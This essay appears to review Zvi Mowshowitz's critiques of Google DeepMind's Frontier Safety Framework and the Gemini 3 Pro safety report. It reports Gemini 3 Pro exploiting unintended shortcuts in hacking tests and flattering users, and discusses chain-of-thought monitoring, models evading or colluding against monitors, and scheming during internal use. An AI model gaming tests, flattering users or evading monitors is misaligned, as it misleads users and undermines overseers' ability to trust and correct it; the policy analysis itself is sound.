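# Zvi Mowshowitz's critiques of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

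## The framework, the promises around it, and how Mowshowitz judges such documents

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's published plan for dealing with the most dangerous abilities its AI models might develop. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. The framework lists the abilities that worry the company, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test models for them and what it will do when a model has them. Version 1 came out in May 2024, and the current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026.

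Several AI companies have a document like this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) had three detailed policies to compare, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A later edition lists twelve.

Zvi Mowshowitz often publishes close readings of AI safety documents in *Don't Worry About the Vase*, his free newsletter, which is mainly about AI. He usually puts out five posts a week, one of them a long roundup of AI news. *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with him as guest, introduces him as "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle". When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, he gave a whole post to its model card, the short document a company publishes with a model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests. He considers himself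 a journalist, but he warns readers that he writes fast, often corrects posts after publication and cannot check every fact.

### How the framework works

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from four risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and machine learning research and development (ML R&D) combined with misalignment. Harmful manipulation means the misuse of a model to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes settings. The last area covers models that speed up AI progress or might work against human control. For each area, the company asks how a model could lead to severe harm and what minimum capability it would need to do so. That minimum is a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

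Suppose Google trains a model called Kestrel (the model and its test scores are invented) that turns out to be very good at breaking into computer networks. The relevant CCL is "cyber uplift level 1". Uplift is the extra help an attacker gets from the model, compared with having no generative AI. A model is at this level if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale". The definition has no numerical threshold, so someone at Google has to judge whether Kestrel meets it.

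Before Kestrel's first general release, staff begin judging it with "early warning evaluations" built around particular attack scenarios. They try to give the model suitable tools and computing time, because people will build such systems around it once it is out. They also set an alert threshold below the CCL, so they can tell when the model may be getting close. Suppose the threshold is eight out of twelve simulated break-ins, and Kestrel manages nine. This means that Kestrel or an improved version might reach the CCL before the next full assessment, not that Kestrel has already reached it.

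The margin the threshold needs depends on how often the company tests. Version 1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for things like better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It roughly equated the sixfold increase with a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The company would design the tests so that a model triggered them at least one such interval before reaching the CCL. Version 3.1 has no such figures. Under it, Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first external deployment, with a possible exception for low-risk deployments such as a small trial with trusted testers. It repeats the full assessment for a later version of the model only if that version has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for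 calling the risk acceptable.

Kestrel has triggered the alert, so staff assess how close it is to the CCL, consulting outside experts if they think they need to, and draw up a response plan. If they find that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply be to change the alert threshold. If they find that Kestrel has reached the CCL, two kinds of safeguard apply.

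Security mitigations stop people from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the model's safety training. Google DeepMind takes its scale of security levels from RAND, a research organisation, and recommends "Security Level 2+" for the cyber CCL. This is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, such as background checks and staff who can respond to an incident at any hour. Google DeepMind doesn't recommend a higher level because it expects automated defence to reduce some of the damage from a theft, and because tighter security hinders innovation.

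Deployment mitigations stop users getting dangerous help from the released model. For Kestrel, they might include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring accounts, verifying who users are, and patching jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals. Testers then try to beat these defences.

The results feed into a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the model's risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Some of the evidence covers how reliably Kestrel refuses harmful requests, how easily testers got past its safeguards, and how many people will have access. Other evidence is about other companies. If a rival already offers a model with the same hacking ability and weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that releasing Kestrel adds less risk, and may count this in favour of release.

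An internal body, which Google DeepMind identifies only as "the appropriate governance function", then reviews the safety case, and Kestrel can be released once that body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Nobody outside the company has to approve the decision. Google must also secure the weights at the recommended level, unless it judges another level adequate. Once it has met that requirement, it may keep developing Kestrel and using it internally without finishing the deployment safeguards, because for misuse risks those are required only for external release. If incidents after release cast doubt on the safety case, staff may revise it and send it back for review.

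For ML R&D, the review also covers high-risk internal uses, not just external release, because a model that can do AI research could cause trouble without being released. Google DeepMind may use how much its own research has sped up, as well as tests, to judge whether a model has reached the ML R&D CCLs.

Version 2 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while working to undermine their control. Version 3 followed in September 2025. The list of risk areas has changed with each new version.

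| Version | Published | Risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 May 2024 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; ML R&D |
| 2 | 4 February 2025 | CBRN; cyber; ML R&D; deceptive alignment (exploratory) |
| 3 | 22 September 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; ML R&D; misalignment (exploratory) |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; ML R&D and misalignment (combined) |

In version 1, "Autonomy" meant the misuse of models that can act on their own over long periods. Google DeepMind dropped it in version 2, explaining that the new section on deceptive alignment covered most of the advanced risk. Version 3.1 has a lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", for harm that is significant but not severe.

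When the framework first appeared, it was partly a plan for the future. Google DeepMind (2024) said in announcing version 1 that existing models could not yet pose the risks it described, and that it aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) reported with version 2 that it had already used the framework in evaluating Gemini 2.0.

### What Google promised to publish

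Outsiders learn how a model did on these tests from its model card and from a longer framework report, which gives the results on the framework's own tests. On its web page about the framework, Google DeepMind points readers to the model cards for summaries and to the reports for full results.

Version 3.1 contains no promise to publish either. Its section on disclosure is mostly about governments. If a model reaches a CCL and poses a material risk that Google has not mitigated, the company will "aim to share" information with the authorities. The promises to the public are in two sets of voluntary commitments.

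Google was one of the companies that made the first set of promises, published in July 2023 as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Under item 6, the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the results of adversarial testing and the safety evaluations the company ran, including tests for dangerous capabilities as far as it can responsibly disclose them.

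The commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's own PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every major Gemini model since then is in scope. If the frontier moves as companies release new models, a Gemini model is in scope only when it is more powerful overall than every other model on the market. The examples make the fixed date the more likely reading, but the wording doesn't quite rule out a moving frontier.

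The second set came out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists "Google / Google DeepMind" among sixteen signatories. The policy archive AGORA holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which risks would be intolerable, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. Three passages bear on publication:

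- The signatories affirm that they will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations", and suitable and unsuitable uses.
- Commitment VII is to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of the rest. It has an exception for details that would increase risk, or that would give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.
- Commitment VIII is to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks.

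The only firm deadline is for the frameworks, which the companies had to publish by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Google published version 1 four days before the Seoul announcement, and Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) dates version 2 to the week before the French summit. Neither text sets a deadline for reports on individual models.

So a company could publish a report weeks after a release and correctly say that it had not missed a deadline. The natural objection is that this reading seems too generous, and the texts give that objection some support.

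*Correction: the second sentence of the paragraph above came out garbled. It should read: "The natural reply is that this reading is too generous, and the texts give that reply some support."*

Under the preamble to the White House commitments, companies have a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", which includes publishing the results. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, so there should be results to publish on release day, though this is an inference from the surrounding text. The campaign group PauseAI argues in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google broke two of the Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

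### The standards Mowshowitz applies

Mowshowitz published his review of version 1, *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, on 18 June 2024. He first thanked the company for writing a framework at all. He wrote that any framework, even an incomplete and unambitious one, is "far better than none at all", because once a plan is public, other people can find its flaws. He still held this view in February 2025, when he reviewed version 2 together with Meta's first framework. He thought Meta's document committed the company to almost nothing, but he was still glad to have it in writing.

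Mowshowitz gives companies only limited credit for publishing a framework, though. "A safety framework you do not adhere to is worth nothing," he wrote in the June 2024 post. He had OpenAI in mind, which in his account had broken a public promise of computing power for safety research. OpenAI had also not shared the risk scorecard for GPT-4o. He found that partly forgivable, since GPT-4o was arguably not much stronger than its predecessor, but a bad precedent. Google's publication promises matter because, without a report on each model, outsiders have little way of telling whether the company followed its framework.

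In the same post he wrote that a framework is "not worth much" if a company keeps to the letter of it and not the spirit. He argued in the February 2025 post that nobody designed these documents to hold up against a company looking for loopholes, so they work only if the people applying them want to be safe. Kestrel's case shows why that is plausible, since a determined team could justify a lot by reading the word "acceptable" loosely. But keeping to the spirit is the hardest of his standards to check. An outsider can compare a release with the text of a framework, but has to guess whether the company is following the spirit from how it behaves elsewhere, and fair-minded readers may guess differently.

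In the February 2025 post, Mowshowitz also explains what a framework is for. He argues that a company should decide what precautions it will take, and what it will not do, before it has a model ready to release, because at that point "it will be easy to justify pushing forward when you shouldn't". He was writing about Meta, and added that a company serious about binding itself would also have a set procedure for loosening its rules.

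Google DeepMind disagrees with at least part of this. In version 3.1 it explains that it cannot always foresee which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose the specific ones when a model reaches the level. This is reasonable for safeguards, because a list of jailbreak defences drawn up years ahead would probably be wrong. It is a weaker reason for not deciding in advance how much risk is too much. Google could leave the choice of safeguards open and still write down beforehand what result would stop it from releasing Kestrel. Version 3.1 sets the procedure and recommends a security level, but leaves the judgement about acceptable risk to the people who will decide on the release.

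## Versions 1 and 2: from "weak and unambitious" to "a step forward"

Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) reviewed version 1 within days of its release, in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*. Mowshowitz published his own review a month later, agreeing that the framework was weak and unambitious and adding that it fell short of his expectations. Version 1 is about six pages long, so most of their objections are easy to check against the text.

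### Aims, plans and the promised halt

Stein-Perlman complained that DeepMind used the word "aim" a lot and never used "commit". He was right about the wording of version 1, which doesn't contain "commit" and presents the test intervals and start date only as aims. Some of the verbs are firmer, though, as in the statement that the company "will formulate a response plan" when a model passes the early warning tests.

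In the comments under Stein-Perlman's post, DeepMind staff replied that they preferred to try the framework out for a while, because the science was young and best practice would change. That is a decent reason to keep the details of the tests flexible. The staff added that they were already running such tests without a formal commitment and had published results for Gemini 1.5. But Stein-Perlman wanted companies to make some hard commitments and distinguish them clearly from what they merely expect to do.

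The bigger problem is that version 1 doesn't specify what the response plan has to contain. It sets out five levels of security, four levels of deployment safeguards and seven CCLs, but doesn't match the CCLs to the levels. For example, one CCL is a model that can significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats, but version 1 doesn't say how well Google would guard that model's weights. Mowshowitz compared the plan to a box labelled "mitigation plan here". Google had already acknowledged this gap by listing the mapping from CCLs to safeguards as future work in version 1. Until the mapping existed, though, nobody could show that Google had broken its framework by protecting a dangerous model too lightly.

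Mowshowitz gave Google more credit on one point than the text supports. In his summary, DeepMind promises to halt development and deployment if a model reaches a CCL before the mitigations are in place. The passage in version 1 describes an earlier point, when a model has passed the early warning tests but the safeguards aren't ready. Google would then "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. So it could respond to a warning by testing more carefully while continuing training.

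The stated purpose of both options was to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security or was released without appropriate safeguards. A company that took this seriously would have to stop at some point, which is probably why Mowshowitz read it as a promise to halt. But "appropriate" was not yet defined, and the framework had no instructions for handling a model that had already reached a CCL.

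The wording got looser in version 2, where Google DeepMind writes that a response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Version 2 is firmer about release, because a model that has reached a CCL can't go on general release until a governance body finds its safety case adequate, but it is looser about development. Google is not alone in this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found many vague commitments, some of which the companies had weakened over time without a clear justification.

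### How high the thresholds are

Mowshowitz asked whether the list of CCLs was the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they control. Autonomy level 1 is a model that can acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. He called that "a five alarm fire" and pointed out that OpenAI put the same ability in its "critical" category, at which training stops. Machine Learning R&D level 2 is the full automation of AI research, which he called the singularity. Stein-Perlman thought six of the seven CCLs would be a very big deal even in ordinary terms.

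The thresholds are high, but this isn't a defect by itself, because the alert is supposed to go off well before a model reaches them. Stein-Perlman made the related point that nobody can call a threshold too high without knowing which safeguards come with it. The position of a CCL would matter much less if Google tightened its security long before a model reached it, but Version 1 doesn't say that Google would do this. A commenter under his post took the height of these "level 1" thresholds as a hint that Google planned little beyond its existing safeguards until a model reached them, which is a fair suspicion about a document with no mitigation plan.

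### How often to test

Google's sixfold interval was wider than those of its two main rivals at the time, Anthropic (fourfold) and OpenAI (twofold). Mowshowitz thought it was "at best pushing it".

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 times the effective compute of the last one it tested. Leaving aside the test of the finished model, the three rules give these checks along the way:

| Rule in mid-2024 | Checks at | Number of checks |
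|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, every 6x | 6x, 36x | 2 |
| Anthropic, every 4x | 4x, 16x, 64x | 3 |
| OpenAI, every 2x | 2x, 4x, 8x, 16x, 32x, 64x | 6 |

Suppose a model becomes good at breaking into networks at around 50x. A check at 64x, under either Anthropic's or OpenAI's rules, would catch this. Google would have last checked at 36x and wouldn't have to check again until 216x, so its staff would learn of the ability only once they had the finished model.

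Google's answer was the safety margin in its alerts, which were meant to go off at least one full interval before the CCL. But to set such an alert, staff have to know how a model performs when it is a factor of six in compute away from being dangerous, and they can only know that if ability grows smoothly with compute. Suppose each doubling of compute lets a model complete one more of twelve simulated break-ins. A factor of six is about 2.6 doublings, so an alert set three break-ins below the CCL leaves enough room. If the score instead jumps from two to eleven within a single doubling, that margin is useless. Under a 2x rule, staff need to predict only one doubling ahead, so they rely less on the assumption of smooth growth.

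They still rely on it. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) object even to OpenAI's rule, because nobody knows that a 1.5x increase can't produce a dangerous capability. Frequent testing is also burdensome, and Mowshowitz found OpenAI's rule, the strictest on paper, the hardest to believe. He cited outside estimates that OpenAI might need as many as eight rounds of tests between GPT-4 and GPT-5, with a pause in training for each, and he doubted that it would do even four.

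Mowshowitz thought Google's second trigger, checking after every three months of fine-tuning, was far better than not looking, but he saw no reason why checks at fixed time intervals should reliably catch problems.

The argument about smoothness came up again in April 2025, when Mowshowitz reviewed a much longer Google paper on AI safety that assumes no large, sudden jumps in ability. He cited GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as past jumps, at least from the outside. Someone who was apparently one of the paper's authors replied that these counted as continuous under its definition and that Google meant its approach to handle larger jumps. They added that a release can look like a leap to users even when the developer saw steady progress, but acknowledged that "of course we could be wrong". This is plausible, but it also supports short intervals between evaluations, since a developer sees steady progress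 only by looking often.

### Persuasion and misalignment

Mowshowitz called persuasion "the obviously missing category" in version 1. DeepMind's researchers had included it in a paper on dangerous capabilities and had tested Gemini 1.5 for it, so he found its absence strange and presumed that the company would fix it. A commenter on his review disagreed, arguing that persuasion shouldn't be a priority yet because AI research, autonomy, hacking and perhaps weapons-related abilities were much more likely to lead to extreme harm, especially over the next few years.

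This is a reasonable argument about where to spend scarce testing effort, but a less convincing reason to leave persuasion out of the document when DeepMind already had the tests. Google doesn't seem to have shared the commenter's view for long. When version 2 came out, again without the category, someone writing as a Google insider told readers of Mowshowitz's newsletter that the company was working on persuasion and that "it just didn't make the publication cut this time". Harmful manipulation became a risk area in version 3.

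Misalignment was the larger gap. Version 1 covers only misuse, meaning harm that people do with a model, and leaves systems that act against humans to future work. DeepMind staff told Stein-Perlman that they had started with misuse because it seemed likely to appear first. Mowshowitz agreed that misaligned models probably weren't an immediate danger, but he was less sure than Google and wanted the company to start checking, perhaps as part of its autonomy tests. He also objected that Google seemed to regard a model as aligned unless something particular went wrong, whereas he considers misalignment the default and thinks alignment takes work. On his view, staff would need positive evidence that nothing is wrong, while on Google's they look for signs of trouble.

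The focus on misuse also affected what counted as deployment. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether the word covered Google's internal use of a model. Staff answered that it meant external deployment unless the text said otherwise. This didn't reassure him, because he worried most about a model scheming or escaping while the lab was using it for AI research.

### What changed in version 2

Mowshowitz reviewed version 2 the week it appeared and called it "definitely a step forward", but still ranked it behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks.

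Version 2 mainly fixed the missing link between CCLs and safeguards. Google DeepMind now recommends a security level for each misuse CCL, and any model that reaches one of these CCLs must go through the same sequence of safeguards, safety case and review before general release. Mowshowitz noted that the safeguards still only had to be "adequate", which left Google a lot of latitude. He also noticed that version 2 mentioned red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, only as a step after deployment. He was right about the misuse section. Version 1 had a deployment level that required a red team to validate the safeguards before release, while version 2 has "assurance evaluations" at that stage, which may or may not mean the same thing.

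Google also redefined the first threshold for machine learning R&D. The example in version 1 was a model that tripled the pace of algorithmic progress, while in version 2 it is AI progress as a whole running at twice its earlier rate. Mowshowitz preferred the new definition because people are worried about overall progress. He gave the baseline as 2024 rates, but the framework uses 2020–2024. The new threshold isn't necessarily lower, despite the smaller number. If better algorithms supply half of all progress and the rest continues as before, tripling their pace doubles the overall rate (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2), so the two thresholds are the same. If algorithms supply less than half, version 2's threshold is higher.

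He suspected that the CBRN and cyber thresholds had gone up as well, and he asked what baseline Google was using. Cyber uplift level 1 required a tenfold cut in the cost of a serious attack. If the baseline is the best model already available, three releases in a row could each cut the cost threefold without reaching the threshold, though together they would cut it 27-fold. A footnote in version 2 sets the baseline for cyber uplift as the AI tools of 2024. The other cyber CCL, a "drastic" reduction in the cost of attacking poorly defended organisations, has no stated baseline. His suspicion has some support on biology, because version 1 had a separate CCL for helping a PhD-level expert create new biological threats and version 2 has no equivalent.

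Mowshowitz was happiest that the framework covered deceptive alignment, which he had not seen in a comparable document. Google defined two levels of "instrumental reasoning". At the first, a model understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that without safeguards Google can't rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. The remedy is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. At the second level the monitor is no longer enough, and the table lists the remedy as future work. Mowshowitz thought monitoring alone would suffice only briefly and might teach a model to evade it. He accepted "future work" as an honest answer, provided that Google would stop if a model reached the second level before a remedy was ready. Version 2 doesn't commit Google to stopping, and has only a general clause that a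 plan "may" include a pause.

Version 2 also added a short section on governance. It named the internal councils that would approve response plans and assigned one of them, the AGI Safety Council, to review how the company applied the framework. Mowshowitz called this a start. He also welcomed what he took to be Google's intention to inform governments about dangerous models even after it had dealt with the risk, but he again read the text too generously. In version 2, as in version 3.1, Google intends to inform governments only about risks it has not mitigated.

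He thought other changes were for the worse. Google replaced the 6x and three-month targets with a plan to test "regularly". He admitted that 6x had been a stingy target and that rigid rules are sometimes foolish, but he didn't trust the companies enough to do without hard numbers. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks later, outsiders no longer had a published testing interval to hold the company to.

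Google also dropped the autonomy category. It pointed to the new section on deceptive alignment and argued that misuse of an autonomous model would require no extra deployment safeguards. Mowshowitz would still have tested for autonomy, so that Google would know when a model had it and could think hard about the implications. This seems right, since a test can be worth running even when its result doesn't trigger a particular safeguard.

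His sharpest disagreement was over security. On RAND's scale, which runs from 1 to 5, he wanted more than Google recommended for every misuse CCL:

| CCL in version 2 | Google's recommendation | What Mowshowitz wanted |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Level 2 | At least level 3 |
| Cyber autonomy 1 and cyber uplift 1 | Level 2 | At least level 3 |
| Machine learning R&D uplift 1 | Level 3 | Roughly level 4 |
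| Machine learning R&D autonomy 1 | Level 4 | More than level 4 |

For the CBRN level, Google DeepMind argues that the attackers it has in mind have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal a model. But they could use weights that a better-equipped thief had stolen and leaked, and Google writes in the same passage that a leak could be "highly damaging". For the cyber levels, it gives the same two reasons as in version 3.1, better defences and the harm to innovation. Mowshowitz didn't accept the first.

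Mowshowitz also asked why Google wouldn't already be at level 2 for every model worth deploying. The commenter who wrote as a Google insider answered, "We totally are," and added that the next level up "requires some work". If so, Google already met the recommendations for three of the five misuse CCLs. The company has since moved a little in his direction. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, describes the current version's "Security Level 2+" as a higher bar for misuse risks.

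### The clause on industry-wide adoption

In the introduction to version 2, Google DeepMind calls the safety of frontier AI "a global public good". It warns that its adoption of the Framework's protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

Mowshowitz liked this passage. He read it as saying that everyone needs to do this, and compared the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can bring down a stag only if they all cooperate. One company's precautions don't make anyone safe if another company releases an equally dangerous model without them. A commenter on his review saw the passage as an escape clause. Google had published version 2 just in time to meet its Seoul commitments, and the commenter asked sarcastically whether those let a company abandon its promises if others were doing worse. The Seoul commitments on frameworks and thresholds contain no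 such condition.

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2, supports the friendlier reading. It calls security "a collective-action problem", in which one company's precautions lose much of their value if the rest of the field doesn't match them. This makes sense for the theft of weights, because securing one model achieves little if a thief can take an equally capable one from another company.

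But the clause goes further than that argument supports. It covers all the protocols in the framework, including the tests, which show what Google's own model can do even if its rivals don't test theirs. Google also doesn't specify which organisations count, how similar their protocols must be, or who decides. A company that wanted a stag hunt to succeed would tell the others exactly what it was waiting for. Mowshowitz described Google's reasoning fairly, but the commenter's reading was closer to what the clause allows. Google seems to have changed its mind, since version 3 no longer makes adoption depend on what others do.

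### MIRI's critique

Collman and colleagues published their critique two months after version 2. Like Mowshowitz, they gave Google credit for addressing deceptive alignment. They were much harder on the clause about pausing, calling it "alarmingly toothless" because the word "may" leaves Google free to continue development and deployment while it considers its safeguards inadequate.

They also asked who would monitor the most capable model, since a weaker AI might be outwitted and a copy of the same model might collude with the one it is watching. They thought Google was wrong to classify AI research under misuse. In their view, the main danger is that the lab itself builds something nobody can control, and security against theft doesn't help with that. Google had partly admitted this in version 2, writing that the risks from automated AI research might call for measures beyond security and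 deployment safeguards.

Their most general complaint is that Google makes "no allowance for false negatives", cases in which a model has a dangerous ability and the tests miss it. This is too strong as worded, because alert thresholds below the CCL, better tools for the model under test and the option of outside evaluators all help to reduce misses. But Google never estimates how often its tests might fail anyway, or says how much risk it would accept after applying its safeguards. Collman and his co-authors want numbers for both, even if they are guesses, and point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure along with the level at which it would halt. They believe that superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, but their request doesn't depend on that belief, since a company with a far more optimistic view could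 also publish its estimates for outsiders to dispute.

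## Version 3 and the Gemini 3 Pro safety report

Version 3, published in September 2025, added a CCL for harmful manipulation, whose absence had puzzled Mowshowitz in 2024. Google DeepMind calls this CCL exploratory and recommends only security level 2 for it, reasoning that manipulation does its damage fairly slowly and that society can defend itself. A company representative told Axios that it had also developed new tests for the risk, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

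Version 3 also broadened the treatment of misalignment. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that safety case reviews at the ML R&D CCLs would now cover large-scale internal deployments, partly because models at these levels might act in ways nobody directed. This partly addresses Stein-Perlman's worry about internal use, but smaller internal deployments and further training still need no such review.

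Mowshowitz covered version 3 only briefly at first. In *Google Strengthens Its Safety Framework*, a section of his weekly roundup, he concluded from Google's own list of updates that the company had "broadly strengthened its framework", and said he hoped to write a fuller analysis. A commenter thought version 3 was worse than version 2 because the section on deceptive models was now merely "exploratory" and "illustrative". The commenter admitted not having read it carefully, and Google had already called its approach exploratory in version 2.

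Mowshowitz also warned that the most important changes in these documents are often subtle, so you have to compare the versions. The comparison shows several changes that Google didn't advertise. Google removed the numbers from the first cyber and ML R&D thresholds. The cyber threshold already has the wording that version 3.1 uses, and the ML R&D threshold now refers to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Flynn and colleagues describe the new definitions as sharper. The new definitions are closer to the harm that Google wants to prevent, but under the old ones an outsider could at least argue about whether a model had cut costs tenfold.

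Version 3 also drops the clause about pausing and no longer names the councils that approve response plans. But Google now measures uplift for every misuse CCL against a world without generative AI, which deals with Mowshowitz's worry about the baseline.

### The first big test of version 3

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published in November 2025, concludes that the model reached no CCL and crossed an alert threshold only for cyber attacks, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had.

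Mowshowitz reviewed the report in *Gemini 3* (2025) and agreed with the main conclusion. He didn't believe that Gemini 3 posed a frontier safety problem or that Google had made a mistake in releasing it, and he was considering it as his everyday model. But he thought it was "seriously misaligned in many ways" in ordinary use, prone to making things up and telling users what they wanted to hear. His complaint about the report was that Google kept withholding key information or making it hard to understand.

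### Cyber attacks

Google's main cyber test was a set of hacking challenges, twelve of them rated hard. Each challenge covered one step of an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the twelve hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven.

Google counts a challenge as solved if any one attempt succeeds, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would solve a challenge about 53% of the time (1 − 0.99^75 ≈ 0.53). This is a sensible way to look for danger, because attackers can also try again, but "11 of 12" doesn't mean that the model usually succeeds. The older models were also tested under different conditions, as Google DeepMind acknowledges in an appendix. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts, but Gemini 3 Pro had longer ones and extra tools, including web search. Some of the jump from six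 to eleven may come from these advantages.

In two of the eleven challenges, the model found a shortcut that the designers hadn't intended. Mowshowitz thought this made the result more troubling and that Google had missed the point, since the model had in effect hacked the hacking test. He also wrote that Google had confirmed the model could win both challenges without the shortcuts. Google said only that its experts had read the transcripts and judged that the model could "likely" do so, and that they had included the two challenges to be on the safe side.

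Gemini 3 Pro was over the alert threshold, so Google needed other evidence that it was below the CCL. Google used a newer set of 13 multi-stage challenges that simulate whole attacks, and the model completed none of them. Mowshowitz objected that Google was excusing a pass on the old test with a failure on a new one "which we aren't showing you at all". That is a bit unfair, because Google describes the new test in outline and gives the score. But a model that gets through three stages of a four-stage attack scores the same as one that fails at the first, and Google doesn't say how far Gemini 3 Pro got or what score would amount to reaching the CCL.

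Mowshowitz believed that Gemini 3 Pro "likely provides substantial cyberattack uplift" and that Google was downplaying it, partly because Anthropic had recently reported on real attacks that used AI. This is in tension with his view that there was no frontier safety problem. The two views are compatible if the uplift is substantial but falls short of "severe scale", a threshold that version 3 leaves to Google's judgement.

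Google also says that its safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed" in this area. Mowshowitz noticed that Google had red teams attack those safeguards but published none of the results. Version 3 requires a safety case only when a model reaches a CCL, so the framework did not require Google to back up the claim.

### Biology and chemistry

The CBRN alert threshold appears to have moved. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed it, and Google at first couldn't rule out that the model had reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the threshold, even though it did significantly better than earlier models on one set of biology questions and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. Google describes the threshold under version 3 as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

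Adjusting the alert threshold may have been reasonable, since Google's later analysis found that Deep Think hadn't reached the CCL, which arguably makes the first alert a false alarm. But Google could have shown this by testing Deep Think against the new threshold and publishing the result. Without that result, outsiders can't tell whether the newer model is less worrying or the alert is less sensitive.

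Google argues that the model is safe in this area because its answers are accurate but neither new nor detailed enough to help someone with modest resources. Experts found that the model mostly saved time. Outside testers agreed with Google's assessment for chemistry and biology, and found that the model sometimes made less skilled users do worse. On radiological and nuclear risks, they rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four grades. Mowshowitz broadly accepted these findings but thought Google was relying on the model's lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up in a laboratory. He saw no good plan for noticing when a model starts to acquire this knowledge, and thought Google was assuming that it would happen gradually and show up in the tests.

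A laboratory trial is the obvious way to check for dangerous uplift, and Google writes that it considered preliminary results from one. In the randomised trial, run by Panoplia Laboratories, novices carried out physical tasks with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone. Google counts the trial among its evidence that there is no dangerous uplift but doesn't give the results, and Mowshowitz asked, "What are we even looking at?" Google may not have been free to publish them, since they were preliminary and came from an outside group, but readers can't give much weight to a trial without its findings.

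### Manipulation

Mowshowitz praised Google for testing for manipulation at all. The other major labs don't treat it as a top-level threat, and he thinks they should. He was much less happy with how Google reported the tests.

The first of Google's two measurements was propensity, or how often the model uses manipulative techniques such as guilt-tripping or false urgency. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade and when instructed only to help a user decide. Google gives no rates, so the size of the increase is unknown.

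The second was efficacy, or whether manipulation works. Google recruited 610 people for an online study. In the main condition, 421 people talked to a chatbot instructed to argue for a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. Google then compared how far the two groups' opinions had moved and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

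Google reported the results as odds ratios, and Mowshowitz picked out two of them, 3.44 and 3.57. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 3.57 means that the odds of changing one's mind, for example, were 3.57 times as high with the chatbot as with the flashcards. To turn this into a number of people, you need to know how many changed their minds after reading the flashcards, which Google doesn't report.

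| Changed their minds with flashcards | Changed their minds with the chatbot, at an odds ratio of 3.57 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 2.5 points |
| 10% | 28% | 18 points |
| 50% | 78% | 28 points |
| 90% | 97% | 7 points |

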